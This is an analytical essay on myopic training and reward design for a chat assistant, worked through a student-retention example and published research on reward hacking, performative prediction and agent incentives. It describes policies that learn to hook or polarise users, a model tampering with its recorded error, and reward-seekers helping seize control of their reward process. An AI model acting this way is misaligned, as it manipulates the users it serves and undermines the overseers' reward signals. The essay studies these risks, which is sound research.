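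The reply-scored set-up clearly satisfies the credit-assignment idea, because the policy never has to connect a reply with something that happened weeks later. Developers did that when they fitted the predictor to old data. Whether the set-up satisfies the idea about effects depends on what "effects" means. The predictor computes the score before the reply has any effect, so nothing that later happens to the student can change the score. But the score is an estimate of an effect, and the policy learns to give replies with high estimates.

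Ngo later used the term "semi-myopia" for training in which the algorithm works one step at a time but the evaluator waits to see the outcome before judging. This spares the supervisor some of the difficult prediction, since a person can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts than after reading the draft. Ngo acknowledged that it is also more open to manipulation.

The early-signs set-up is semi-myopic, because the predictor g takes in a week of the student's behaviour before it scores the reply. That week of data raises the forecast for the Streak answer from 0.58 to 0.95. The refit set-up delays the same effect. The predictor scores a reply without data on what that reply led to, but the next version learns from what replies of that kind led to.

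The MONA paper requires more than a one-step objective. Farquhar and colleagues write that, to prevent multi-step reward hacking, approval should not depend on direct observations of the action's consequences. In one of their experiments, hacking returned when approval did depend on them. They accept slow and expensive forms of approval, such as prediction markets or whole research projects, provided these do not use the real outcome. By that standard, the early-signs set-up is not an instance of MONA, even though it passes the γ = 0 test. The reply-scored set-up comes closest, although its predictor learned from the outcomes of an earlier assistant's replies.

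Abram Demski, who had tried to define myopia a few months earlier, concluded from the exchange that it was not very meaningful to classify training as myopic by a surface feature such as whether the algorithm adds up several rewards. He suggested that a useful concept of myopic training would describe optimisation in which small errors in the training signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome, but he did not know how to define it precisely.

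### What happens when the forecasts add up

Demski's criterion helps explain what the one-step definition gets right about the summed set-up, where training maximises the total of the forecasts from two sessions. Plain scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, Flattering 1.32 and Hook 1.44. Streak scores 0.58 + 0.95 = 1.53, so the policy learns to give the Streak answer. That answer has the lowest actual retention of the four, at 0.55, and the lowest forecast in the first session.

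Streak wins because the policy can use the first session to create the daily visits that make the predictor's forecast too high, then receive that forecast as reward in the second. Adding up the forecasts wouldn't be enough to cause this. If both forecasts were exact on average, the totals would be 1.20, 1.20, 1.40 and 1.10, and Hook would win again.

Summing can also fail when the forecasts are right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix up what a person wants for its own sake with what the person wants as a means to it. Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In each state the agent can move or stay. From the common state, moving succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, moving always leads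 to the terminal goal, and the agent then returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step over the long run.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. This matches the formula ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) in the earlier, longer version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which includes the proofs. An agent that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 on every step, the worst possible average.

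Now suppose the training reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, or 1, instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 1 per step. An agent that keeps moving collects 1 + 20 = 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Training on this reward therefore produces an agent that stops one step short of the goal and never leaves. This happens only if the agent has to wait long enough before it can try again, which for this reward error means ε must be below 1/19. With ε = 1/15, the value in Marklund and colleagues' diagram, a full cycle takes only 17 steps and yields about 1.24 per step, so the agent moves on.

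They define the mistake in general terms. A training reward r̂ conflates reward with value if, after rescaling it and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. V* is the value of a state, measured as the total reward above or below the long-run average that an optimal agent can expect from there. The number β, the degree of conflation, is the weight on value.

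With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the true rewards are 0 at the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal and 20 at the prize. If the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal's value is about 18.6 and the prize's is about 19.8. These two values are close because the instrumental goal is one step from the prize. With β = 0.1, the training reward at the instrumental goal is about 0.96, and the agent stays there. This happens once β passes roughly 0.06.

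Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this can happen however small the degree of conflation is. If β never falls below some fixed positive amount, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average training reward earns a true average of −1. Their proof covers M above 9/β² and ε below β/3, which for β = 0.1 means a prize above 900 and a success probability below 1/30. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the case with M = 20 shows.

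Conflation may be common, because people who compare two options usually consider what each will lead to. The standard method for learning a reward from human comparisons assumes that people judge only the reward in the segment they are shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people look ahead when comparing single steps, the method recovers V* plus a constant given unlimited data, so β is 1. The agent then gets stuck in the three-state example whenever M is slightly above 1. A predicted-outcome reward is similar by design, since it is meant to reward value before the outcome arrives.

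The one-step objective makes a difference here. Suppose two agents are given V* as their reward, with M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The first agent chooses the action whose next state has the highest expected V* and ignores everything after that. At the instrumental goal, staying gives 18.6 and moving gives 19.8, so it moves. In the common state, trying to move gives 0.186 on average and staying gives 0, so it tries to move. This behaviour is optimal, and its true reward is 0.186 per step. The second agent maximises the long-run average of V*. Staying at the instrumental goal gives it 18.6 on every step, while a full cycle gives 18.6 + 19.8 every 102 steps, or about 0.38 per step. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

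The same forecast is therefore harmful when an agent accumulates it but not when an agent maximises it once. This is an inference from the equations, because Marklund and colleagues prove results only about agents that accumulate the training reward. The instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 only because an optimal agent would go on to the terminal goal. The accumulating agent collects that 18.6 repeatedly and never goes on to the terminal goal.

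Accumulating reward is safe if the reward measures only the quality of each choice. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Knox and others that used the optimal advantage (the action's value minus the state's value, Q* − V*) as a reward. In the three-state example, this gives a reward of 0 for moving and about −1.19 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. Knox and colleagues showed that this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But when they learned the advantage approximately from data, agents that accumulated it performed poorly in a set of simple environments.

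Marklund and colleagues expect the trap wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states with high reward but can easily revisit a state with high value and little reward. They point to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed towards a key and then stayed at the top of a ladder. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A learned reward would probably be high for the one-minute exercises because they lead to recovery. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so an AI that maximizes total reward could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

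An AI therapist that maximised an accurate forecast of recovery once per session would lengthen the exercise as soon as that gave the highest forecast. But the forecast must rank the next actions correctly, just as the one-step agent in the three-state example needs V* to be higher at the terminal goal than at the instrumental one. In the essay example, the predictor g wrongly ranks Streak first. The early-signs policy maximises that forecast once, with γ = 0, and gives the same answer as the summed policy.

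## Which consequences does the training gradient respond to?

The discount rate sets how many steps count, but not how long each step takes. A definition based on the training gradient depends instead on how long after a reply an event can happen and still change the update that training makes because of that reply. Three of the chat assistant's four set-ups have a discount rate of zero, but this length of time is different in each.

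### The update for one reply

A language model's parameters are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and engineers write them together as θ. The gradient of the average reward shows how fast that average would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Policy-gradient training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in that direction. For the reply-scored set-up, the gradient is

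∇J = E[f(x, a) ∇log π(a | x)]

J is the average of the forecast f(x, a) over conversations x and replies a, and π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives reply a in conversation x. ∇log π(a | x) is the direction to change the parameters to make that reply more likely, and f(x, a) sets the size of the step. Engineers usually subtract the average forecast from f, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

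Suppose the policy in the essay example stores one adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient for each score is then the answer's probability multiplied by the gap between its forecast and the average forecast. If each answer has a probability of one quarter, the average forecast is 0.64, and the gradient is +0.020 for Hook, +0.005 for Flattering, −0.010 for Plain and −0.015 for Streak. All these numbers are available as soon as the policy finishes the reply, before the student reads it.

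In the summed set-up with two sessions, the gradient is

∇J = E[(f₁ + f₂) ∇log π(a₁ | x₁) + f₂ ∇log π(a₂ | x₂)]

where f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts in the two sessions. The formula is lopsided because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) begins with a version that multiplies every action's term by the total reward, then drops the earlier rewards for this reason. The second reply therefore gets no credit for f₁, but the first reply gets credit for f₂, which the predictor computes a week later.

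The first answer's totals range from 1.20 for Plain to 1.53 for Streak and average 1.3725. The gradients are now −0.043 for Plain, −0.013 for Flattering, +0.017 for Hook and +0.039 for Streak. Training on the sum therefore pushes Streak up the most, whereas training on single forecasts pushed it down the most.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender close to this set-up. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The engineers also trained a model to predict a user's feedback on each item from the earlier items and the feedback on them. When the recommender chooses an item, it can sample many possible sequences of items, add up the discounted rewards that the feedback model predicts for each, and show only the first item of the sequence with the highest total. This lookahead needs no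 gradient, so someone who examined only the training updates would miss it.

A strict derivation from the discounted objective multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. If a γ = 0 learner meets the same student repeatedly, this factor is 1 for the first reply and 0 for all the others, so the policy would learn only from first replies. Implementations usually leave the factor out. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) points out that the resulting update captures how the parameters change the value of each state, but not how they change which states come up. Training therefore improves the assistant's answer to each conversation without accounting for how the assistant affects which conversations students bring to it.

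### Carlsmith's incentivized episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed the term "incentivized episode" in *Two concepts of an "episode"* for the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. If a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, the episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update could have responded to anything after 1 July.

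Carlsmith contrasts this with the intuitive episode, the natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. He warns that the two can differ, and says that checking requires a close look at the training process, preferably with experiments. A short incentivized episode also doesn't guarantee short-term goals. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting coins indefinitely. If that goal earns the same reward within the ten minutes, no update will remove it.

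The table applies the concept to the chat assistant.

| Set-up | Latest event that can change the update for a reply | Incentivized episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-scored | The end of the reply | The reply |
| Early-signs | The student's behaviour seven days later | One week |
| Summed | The forecast in the last session | One week in the two-session example |
| Refit | The end of the reply within a round; the student's status on day 30 once developers retrain the predictor | The reply within a round, about 30 days across rounds |

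In the reply-scored set-up, nothing that happens to the current student can affect the update. The gradient does depend on events a month after a reply, because the predictor's weights reflect what students did over 30 days, but those students were responding to an older assistant.

Suppose a software fault closes every student's account 20 days after they receive the Hook answer. A policy trained on real 30-day outcomes would soon get no reward for Hook and would stop giving it. The frozen predictor would keep scoring Hook at 0.72, so the reply-scored policy would keep giving it. In the refit set-up, the policy would stop giving Hook after the next retraining.

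### When a forecast and an outcome give the same gradient

Without the fault, the two kinds of training can be impossible to tell apart by their results. Let Y be 1 if the student is active on day 30 and 0 otherwise. A policy trained on the real outcome has the gradient E[Y ∇log π(a | x)]. The average of Y for a given conversation and reply is the true retention probability. If the predictor's forecast f(x, a) equals that probability, then

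E[Y ∇log π(a | x)] = E[f(x, a) ∇log π(a | x)]

The average updates are identical, so with enough data, training on predicted outcomes and training on real outcomes produce the same policy. Individual updates are much noisier with real outcomes, because Y is always 0 or 1. The predictor in the essay example is not exact, but the policy settles on Hook under either kind of training. Yet the incentivized episode is 30 days when training on real outcomes and a single reply when training on predicted ones.

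Carlsmith considered this problem in a footnote, imagining a supervisor who predicts how many gold coins an action will lead to and applies the gradient before anyone can count them. If the predictions are perfect, the gradients match those based on the real count. He wrote that if the episode extends to the day of the count when the real count is used, it plausibly does so when perfect predictions are used. He nevertheless left predictions out of his definition of the episode and required that the consequences actually happen and then influence the gradient.

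This decision leaves two descriptions of the incentivized episode in conflict. Carlsmith first describes it as the period that training actively punishes the model for not optimising. By that description, the episode in the reply-scored set-up extends to day 30, because a policy that ignores retention and gives the best-rated answer, Flattering, earns 0.66 instead of 0.72. By the causal description, the episode ends with the reply. Carlsmith acknowledges similar cases, such as a company that rewards a model now for actions that look profitable in the long run. He finds it more natural to say that training in such cases directly pressures the model towards the long-term goal, but he still classifies that goal as lying beyond the episode. He admits that a precise definition may be difficult.

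The causal version is the useful one when the concern is that a system will interfere with its own reward. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeking model trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if this increased its reward within the month. A policy scored by a frozen predictor, by contrast, gets no extra reward for falsifying the record of who was active on day 30. But if the concern is that the assistant's replies will shape what students do next month, the causal version gives false reassurance, because a hook brings students back whether the reward came from a forecast or a count.

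The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) has the closest comparison from a deployed system, a video recommender. Its engineers trained one version on a reward model's predictions and another on signals from real users. In a live test, the version trained on predictions increased watch time by 0.537% and video views by 0.505%, while the version trained on real signals increased them by 0.610% and 0.647%. The engineers preferred the real signals partly because a policy can exploit errors in a reward model. The gap is small, but these signals arrive soon after a recommendation, when prediction is easiest, and a 30-day forecast has more room for error.

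### The channel that training leaves out

The refit set-up adds a complication, because the policy affects the predictor that scores it. Developers fit the predictor's parameters φ to data from the deployed policy, so φ depends on θ, and the average forecast after retraining is

J(θ) = E[f(x, a; φ(θ))]

where the policy with parameters θ chooses the replies. Changing θ changes J in two ways, so the full gradient has two terms:

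∇J = E[f(x, a; φ) ∇log π(a | x)] + E[∇f(x, a; φ(θ))]

In the last term, the reply is held fixed and the gradient measures how its forecast would change if developers deployed a slightly different policy and retrained the predictor on the results. I will call the two terms the direct channel and the retraining channel. (The kinds of conversation that students start may also depend on θ, which would add a third term.)

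Ordinary training computes only the direct channel. φ is held constant while the policy trains, so its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. The standard theory makes the same assumption. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the policy gradient treats everything except the policy as constant. The proof in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that the rewards and transitions for a given action not depend on the policy, but in the refit set-up they do.

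An addition to the essay example shows how much this can matter. Consider only Plain and Hook, and suppose their actual retention rates of 0.60 and 0.70 hold as long as Plain is the usual answer. If every student got Hook every time, they would tire of it, and retention after Hook would fall to 0.55. Students who had come to expect a cliffhanger would also be more likely to drift away after a complete answer, so retention after Plain would fall to 0.50. If p is the share of replies that use Hook, and the rates change in a straight line between these extremes, average retention is

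(1 − p)(0.60 − 0.10p) + p(0.70 − 0.15p) = 0.60 − 0.05p²

The best policy for the developers is therefore always to answer Plain. But the direct channel pushes towards Hook at every p, with strength 0.10 − 0.05p, because Hook beats Plain whichever world the students currently live in. The retraining channel pushes towards Plain with strength 0.10 + 0.05p. At p = 0.5 the strengths are 0.075 and 0.125, so the full gradient points towards Plain, while ordinary training moves towards Hook and ends up at 0.55.

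The omission hurts the developers in this example, but it can protect users in others. Suppose that discouraging students from using other study tools lowers the forecast for that reply by 0.02, but raises all later forecasts by 0.05 once the habit has spread. Following the full gradient would produce an assistant that steers students away from other tools. Ordinary training would not reinforce this behaviour, because the discouraging reply scores worse than the alternatives.

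Abram Demski described the general pattern in a forum post, *Partial Agency*. In game theory, a player's strategy can affect the player's payoff by two routes: through the moves it produces, and through the other players' knowledge of it. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept, each player chooses the best moves while treating the others' expectations as fixed. Demski compared this to a stop-gradient, which makes the training software treat one part of a calculation as a constant. A driver in a game of chicken who optimised through both routes would go straight more often than is sensible in a single round, because opponents would learn to swerve.

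He argued that ordinary training on examples has the same structure. Suppose a network could give a slightly worse answer to one question in a way that made a later question much easier. The small loss on the first question counts against the parameters that caused it, but the gain on the later question reinforces whatever parameters produced the later answer, which need not be the ones that made the question easier. Parameters that benefit from the manipulation without contributing to the loss grow stronger, and the manipulation tends to die out.

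Demski offered this as a rough intuition and noted an exception. If training produces a model that itself plans towards a goal, the same planning machinery might both make the later question easy and answer it, and would be rewarded for both. Wei Dai also objected in the comments that a model might learn to minimize the number in the computer's memory that records its error, and then tamper with that number while answering the current question. Demski agreed and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than he had thought. For the assistant, the equivalent is a reply that exploits a flaw in the predictor. Leaving out the retraining channel doesn't prevent this, because the reply works through the direct channel.

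### Stable policies and optimal ones

Statisticians have studied this feedback in detail, though for models that predict and not for policies that act. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two goals:

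stable: θ = the parameters with the lowest error on D(θ), with the data held fixed

optimal: θ = the parameters with the lowest error when the data change along with them

If developers retrain a stable model on the data it generates, they get the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model after deployment, but retraining it may produce a different model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin has two mirror-image states. In one, it lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the feedback, and the model forecasts ½ + θ. Without feedback, the best θ is μ. With feedback, the stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

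With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a model fitted without accounting for the feedback starts at θ = 0.2. The coin then lands heads 72% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.22, then 0.222, and θ settles at about 0.2222. This stable model forecasts 72.2%, which matches the true probability of heads. The optimal model has θ = 0.25 and forecasts 75%, although the true probability is 72.5%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, enough to lower the average squared error from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

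In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separate the two sources of improvement and call them learning and steering. Learning reduces the error on the current data, and steering moves the data to where the error is lower. In the coin example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error on the current data by 0.0008, but steering reduces the error by 0.0014. Retraining rewards only learning. Their formula for retraining by gradient steps evaluates each update on data from the current model and has no term for how the update will change those data.

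Developers in the refit set-up do something close to repeated retraining. In the Plain and Hook example, always giving Hook is the stable policy and always giving Plain is the optimal one. Retraining on Plain data moves the policy to Hook, since Hook scores 0.70 and Plain scores 0.60. Retraining on Hook data keeps it there, since Hook scores 0.55 and Plain scores 0.50.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model when the error function is smooth and strongly curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart. The error functions of large neural networks don't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that repeatedly retraining a chatbot will converge.

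Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the version with a policy, which matches the refit set-up most closely. They write a policy's value as a function of two policies, the one that is acting and the one whose deployment shaped the rewards and transitions. Earlier methods retrain with the second policy held fixed and reach a stable policy. Optimising both together requires the full gradient, including the retraining channel. Chen and Huang estimate this gradient by trying slightly different policies and measuring the reward each earns in the environment that results from deploying it. They prove that this method reaches the optimal policy efficiently if the objective also rewards randomness in the policy strongly enough relative to how much the environment shifts.

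For a chat assistant, each such trial would require deploying a policy, waiting 30 days and retraining the predictor. An engineer is unlikely to do this by accident, which supports the view that the refit set-up leaves out the retraining channel.

It is also unclear whether developers should want the optimum. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) calculated how forecasts change the population. Suppose that 60% of people would have some outcome without a forecast, and that a forecast pulls the real share a quarter of the way towards itself. By their formula, the forecaster with the lowest error announces 65%, which raises the real share to 61.25%. A naive forecaster announces 60%, which leaves the share unchanged. If people react against forecasts, as drivers do when an app predicts an empty road, the naive forecaster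 shifts the population more.

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to this case and studies when repeated retraining keeps up with the changes. Retention might drop after a new version of the assistant because of the version or because the term ended, and the retrained predictor would reflect both effects.

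### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The theory predicts that a one-step learner will ignore its influence on its own future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this prediction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it.

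In the main test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The agent has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting, and a discount rate of 0. A myopic agent should defect, so defecting counts as passing the test.

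Almost all agents trained with plain REINFORCE passed. Carlsmith questioned why this should happen. In a similar game, an agent that happens to start a round in a good position gets a much higher reward than it expected. That might reinforce whatever it does there, including the cooperative habit that led to the good position.

The formula at the start of this section implies that plain REINFORCE trains the agent to defect. The reward is the sum of a part that depends on the previous move and a part that depends on the current one. The agent samples its current move from its policy without seeing the previous move, so the first part reinforces cooperation and defection in ways that cancel out on average. That leaves the second part, which is higher when the agent defects.

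Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents train in parallel. Every T steps, copies of the best 20% replaced the worst 20%, and the learning rates changed at random. Agents were ranked only by their reward on the last step of each interval. Each agent still trained with γ = 0, but large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate.

This happened even with T = 1, when the selection horizon is no longer than the agents' own. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward than an agent that habitually defects. Copying whole agents on the basis of their latest reward therefore favours habitual cooperation. A control experiment isolated the other possible cause, a longer horizon. When an outer REINFORCE loop maximised the summed reward over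 the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

### Leaks through averages

Another control experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0, which averages the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. The agent picked at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. These runs began with one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5, and the first round followed a cooperative move. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

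This happens because each action's average reflects both what the action leads to and the circumstances in which the agent takes it. When the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns +0.5 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, earning −0.5 each time, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating again. Both averages hovered around −0.07 in the cooperative runs, while in the runs that ended in defection they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. REINFORCE and Q-learning had the same rewards and the same discount rate, so the one-step definition of myopia cannot distinguish between them.

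A retention predictor also averages what followed each kind of reply, so the refit set-up could leak in the same way. Suppose the developers pool equal amounts of data from two earlier versions of the assistant, one that gave Plain 95% of the time and a later one that gave Hook 95% of the time. Under the assumptions above, retention was about 0.60 after Plain and 0.69 after Hook in the first period, and about 0.51 and 0.56 in the second. Hook did better in both periods, but the pooled averages are 0.59 for Plain and 0.56 for Hook, because most of the Plain replies come from the first period, when students were fresh, and most of the Hook replies come from the second, when they were tired.

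A policy trained on these forecasts with γ = 0 would choose Plain, which is better only if you count the effect of today's replies on later students. With different assumptions, the same leak could reward an assistant for making its users dependent. Fitting the predictor to data from one version at a time, or telling it which version produced each reply, would close the leak. These conclusions are inferences from the example's arithmetic and assume that the predictor cannot work out the period from the conversation.

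### Swapping environments, and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to whichever agent arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping cut cooperation nearly to the level of plain REINFORCE, although cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with 10 agents and T = 1. None of the Q-learning agents trained with swapping ended up mostly cooperating.

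They also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click. Seeing the top article makes users more interested in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic already interested them. The network can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what users like, or by changing who visits and what they want.

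Over 20 trials with 20 networks each, adding population-based training made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests shift faster, and the interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. Population-based training caused extra shift only among networks with an accuracy above about 60%, and below that it caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and without population-based training it slowed learning. The researchers think it suits this environment badly because the copies drift apart and the best recommendations come to differ between them.

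Krueger and colleagues call their simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They built the audience shift into it, and the results depended on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how much real recommenders change their audiences. It is more useful for showing that selection among competing systems can reward a shift that the systems' own training ignores, and that stronger systems exploited the shift more.

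Companies that build chatbots already have a selection step of this kind. They train several candidates, test them on live users for a few weeks and keep the one with the best engagement. Each candidate may have learned only from one-step rewards, but the choice between them depends on everything they did to their users during the test. Carlsmith calls such processes outer loops and expects them to exert much weaker pressure than the gradient. The prisoner's dilemma results fit that expectation, because population-based training produced cooperation only with large populations and short intervals, while these companies compare several candidates over a few weeks.

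Context swapping would be an awkward fix for this leak. Developers would have to rotate each user among the candidates, perhaps daily, so that no candidate benefited from the habits it had created. But the experiment is meant to measure 30-day retention, and with rotation they could not attribute a user's presence on day 30 to any one candidate.

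## Does the policy gain by controlling the user's future?

Context swapping is meant to stop a system from benefiting from the habits it creates. Researchers can check in advance whether a training set-up lets a policy gain this way. They draw a graph of which variables affect which, then look for a path from the policy's action to the user's later state and on to the policy's reward. By this test, a policy is myopic about the user's future if no such path exists.

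### Reading a causal influence diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this graph a causal influence diagram. Each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. A decision node is a variable the agent sets. A utility node is a quantity the agent maximises, and no other node depends on it. All the other nodes are structure nodes, often called chance nodes, whose values depend on their causes and on random influences. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

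An earlier paper by much the same group, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects the test results both directly and by reducing attendance, so the lecturer has a reason to use the decision to control attendance. Illness also reduces attendance, but the lecturer cannot control illness through this decision.

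Older definitions counted every variable that the agent would like to change. Under those, as Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which also requires that the agent can affect the variable. Let U be the reward that follows from an optimal decision. Now suppose that everything follows from that decision except one variable X, which takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. Call the resulting reward U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

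E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

The difference between the two sides is the part of the decision's effect on the reward that passes through X.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path, with all its arrows pointing the same way, runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides, so U(X_d) equals U. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility, so the two are again equal. They also show that for any graph with such a path, one can choose the relationships behind the arrows so that the incentive exists. A path therefore makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it.

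The theorem covers one decision at a time. When a policy makes several decisions, the analyst assumes a fixed policy for the later ones and treats the first as the only decision.

### The four set-ups as graphs

In the reply-scored set-up, the frozen predictor f reads only the conversation and the reply. Two branches leave the reply and never meet:

reply → forecast (the reward)

reply → student's next week → student on day 30

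No arrow leads from the student back to the reward, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive on anything the student does later.

The early-signs set-up moves one arrow. The predictor g reads the student's behaviour during the week after the reply, and the reply reaches the reward only through that week:

reply → student's next week → forecast (the reward)

student's next week → student on day 30

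The policy can now have an incentive to influence the student's week, but it still has none to influence what happens on day 30, because the predictor makes its forecast before then.

The summed set-up has two utility nodes, one for each session's forecast:

first reply → first forecast

first reply → student's next week → second conversation → second forecast

The first reply can earn reward by affecting the student's week and the second conversation. With more sessions, it could also earn reward by affecting every later conversation. The last reply can't earn reward this way, because no later forecast counts.

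The essay example shows whether these possible incentives are real. For each set-up, the table gives the reward for the best reply and the reward the same reply would get if the student then behaved as they do after the Plain answer. For comparison, the last row adds a policy trained on real 30-day retention.

| Set-up | Best reply | Reward | Reward if the student had behaved as after Plain | Incentive on the student's later state |
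|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-scored | Hook | 0.72 | 0.72 | No |
| Early-signs | Streak | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes, for one week |
| Summed | Streak | 1.53 | 1.18 | Yes, until the second session |
| Real outcome | Hook | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes, until day 30 |

The early-signs row shows that a one-step reward can create an incentive to control the user, because a week of the student's life passes between the reply and its score. If the policy starts by giving each answer a quarter of the time, the average forecast is 0.7325, and only Streak's is higher. The gradient is +0.054 for Streak, −0.003 for Hook, −0.018 for Flattering and −0.033 for Plain. The early-signs policy therefore moves toward Streak from the first update, whereas the same starting policy moves away from it in the reply-scored set-up.

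The real-outcome policy has an incentive to control the student further into the future than the early-signs policy does, but it makes the better choice. The early-signs policy's reward depends on the first week, so it counts the visits that Streak brings and leaves out the students who later give up. The incentive to control a person is therefore a poor measure of how badly a policy will treat them. Their treatment also depends heavily on which part of their future the reward is based on.

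Learning algorithms can discover and act on the incentive in the summed set-up. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender with Q-learning on simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new opinions would succeed more reliably. The simulation allowed users to be polarised, so the result does not show how easily real users' opinions would change.

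For the refit set-up, the answer depends on which rewards count:

reply → forecast in this round

reply → student on day 30 → retrained predictor → forecasts in the next round

If this round's forecast is the only utility node, the graph is the same as the reply-scored one, and the policy has no incentive to control the student's later state. If the next round's forecasts are also utility nodes, the student's status on day 30 and the predictor both lie on a path to reward.

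Counting later rounds can change which reply is best. In the previous section's example, Hook retains 70% of students and Plain 60% while Plain is the usual answer, but Hook retains only 55% once it becomes the usual answer. Suppose the developers use one answer for the first round, retrain the predictor, and then use Hook, which the retrained predictor ranks higher whichever answer came first. Counting only the first round, Hook is better, 0.70 to 0.60. Counting both rounds, starting with Plain is better, with a total of 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 compared with 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25 for starting with Hook.

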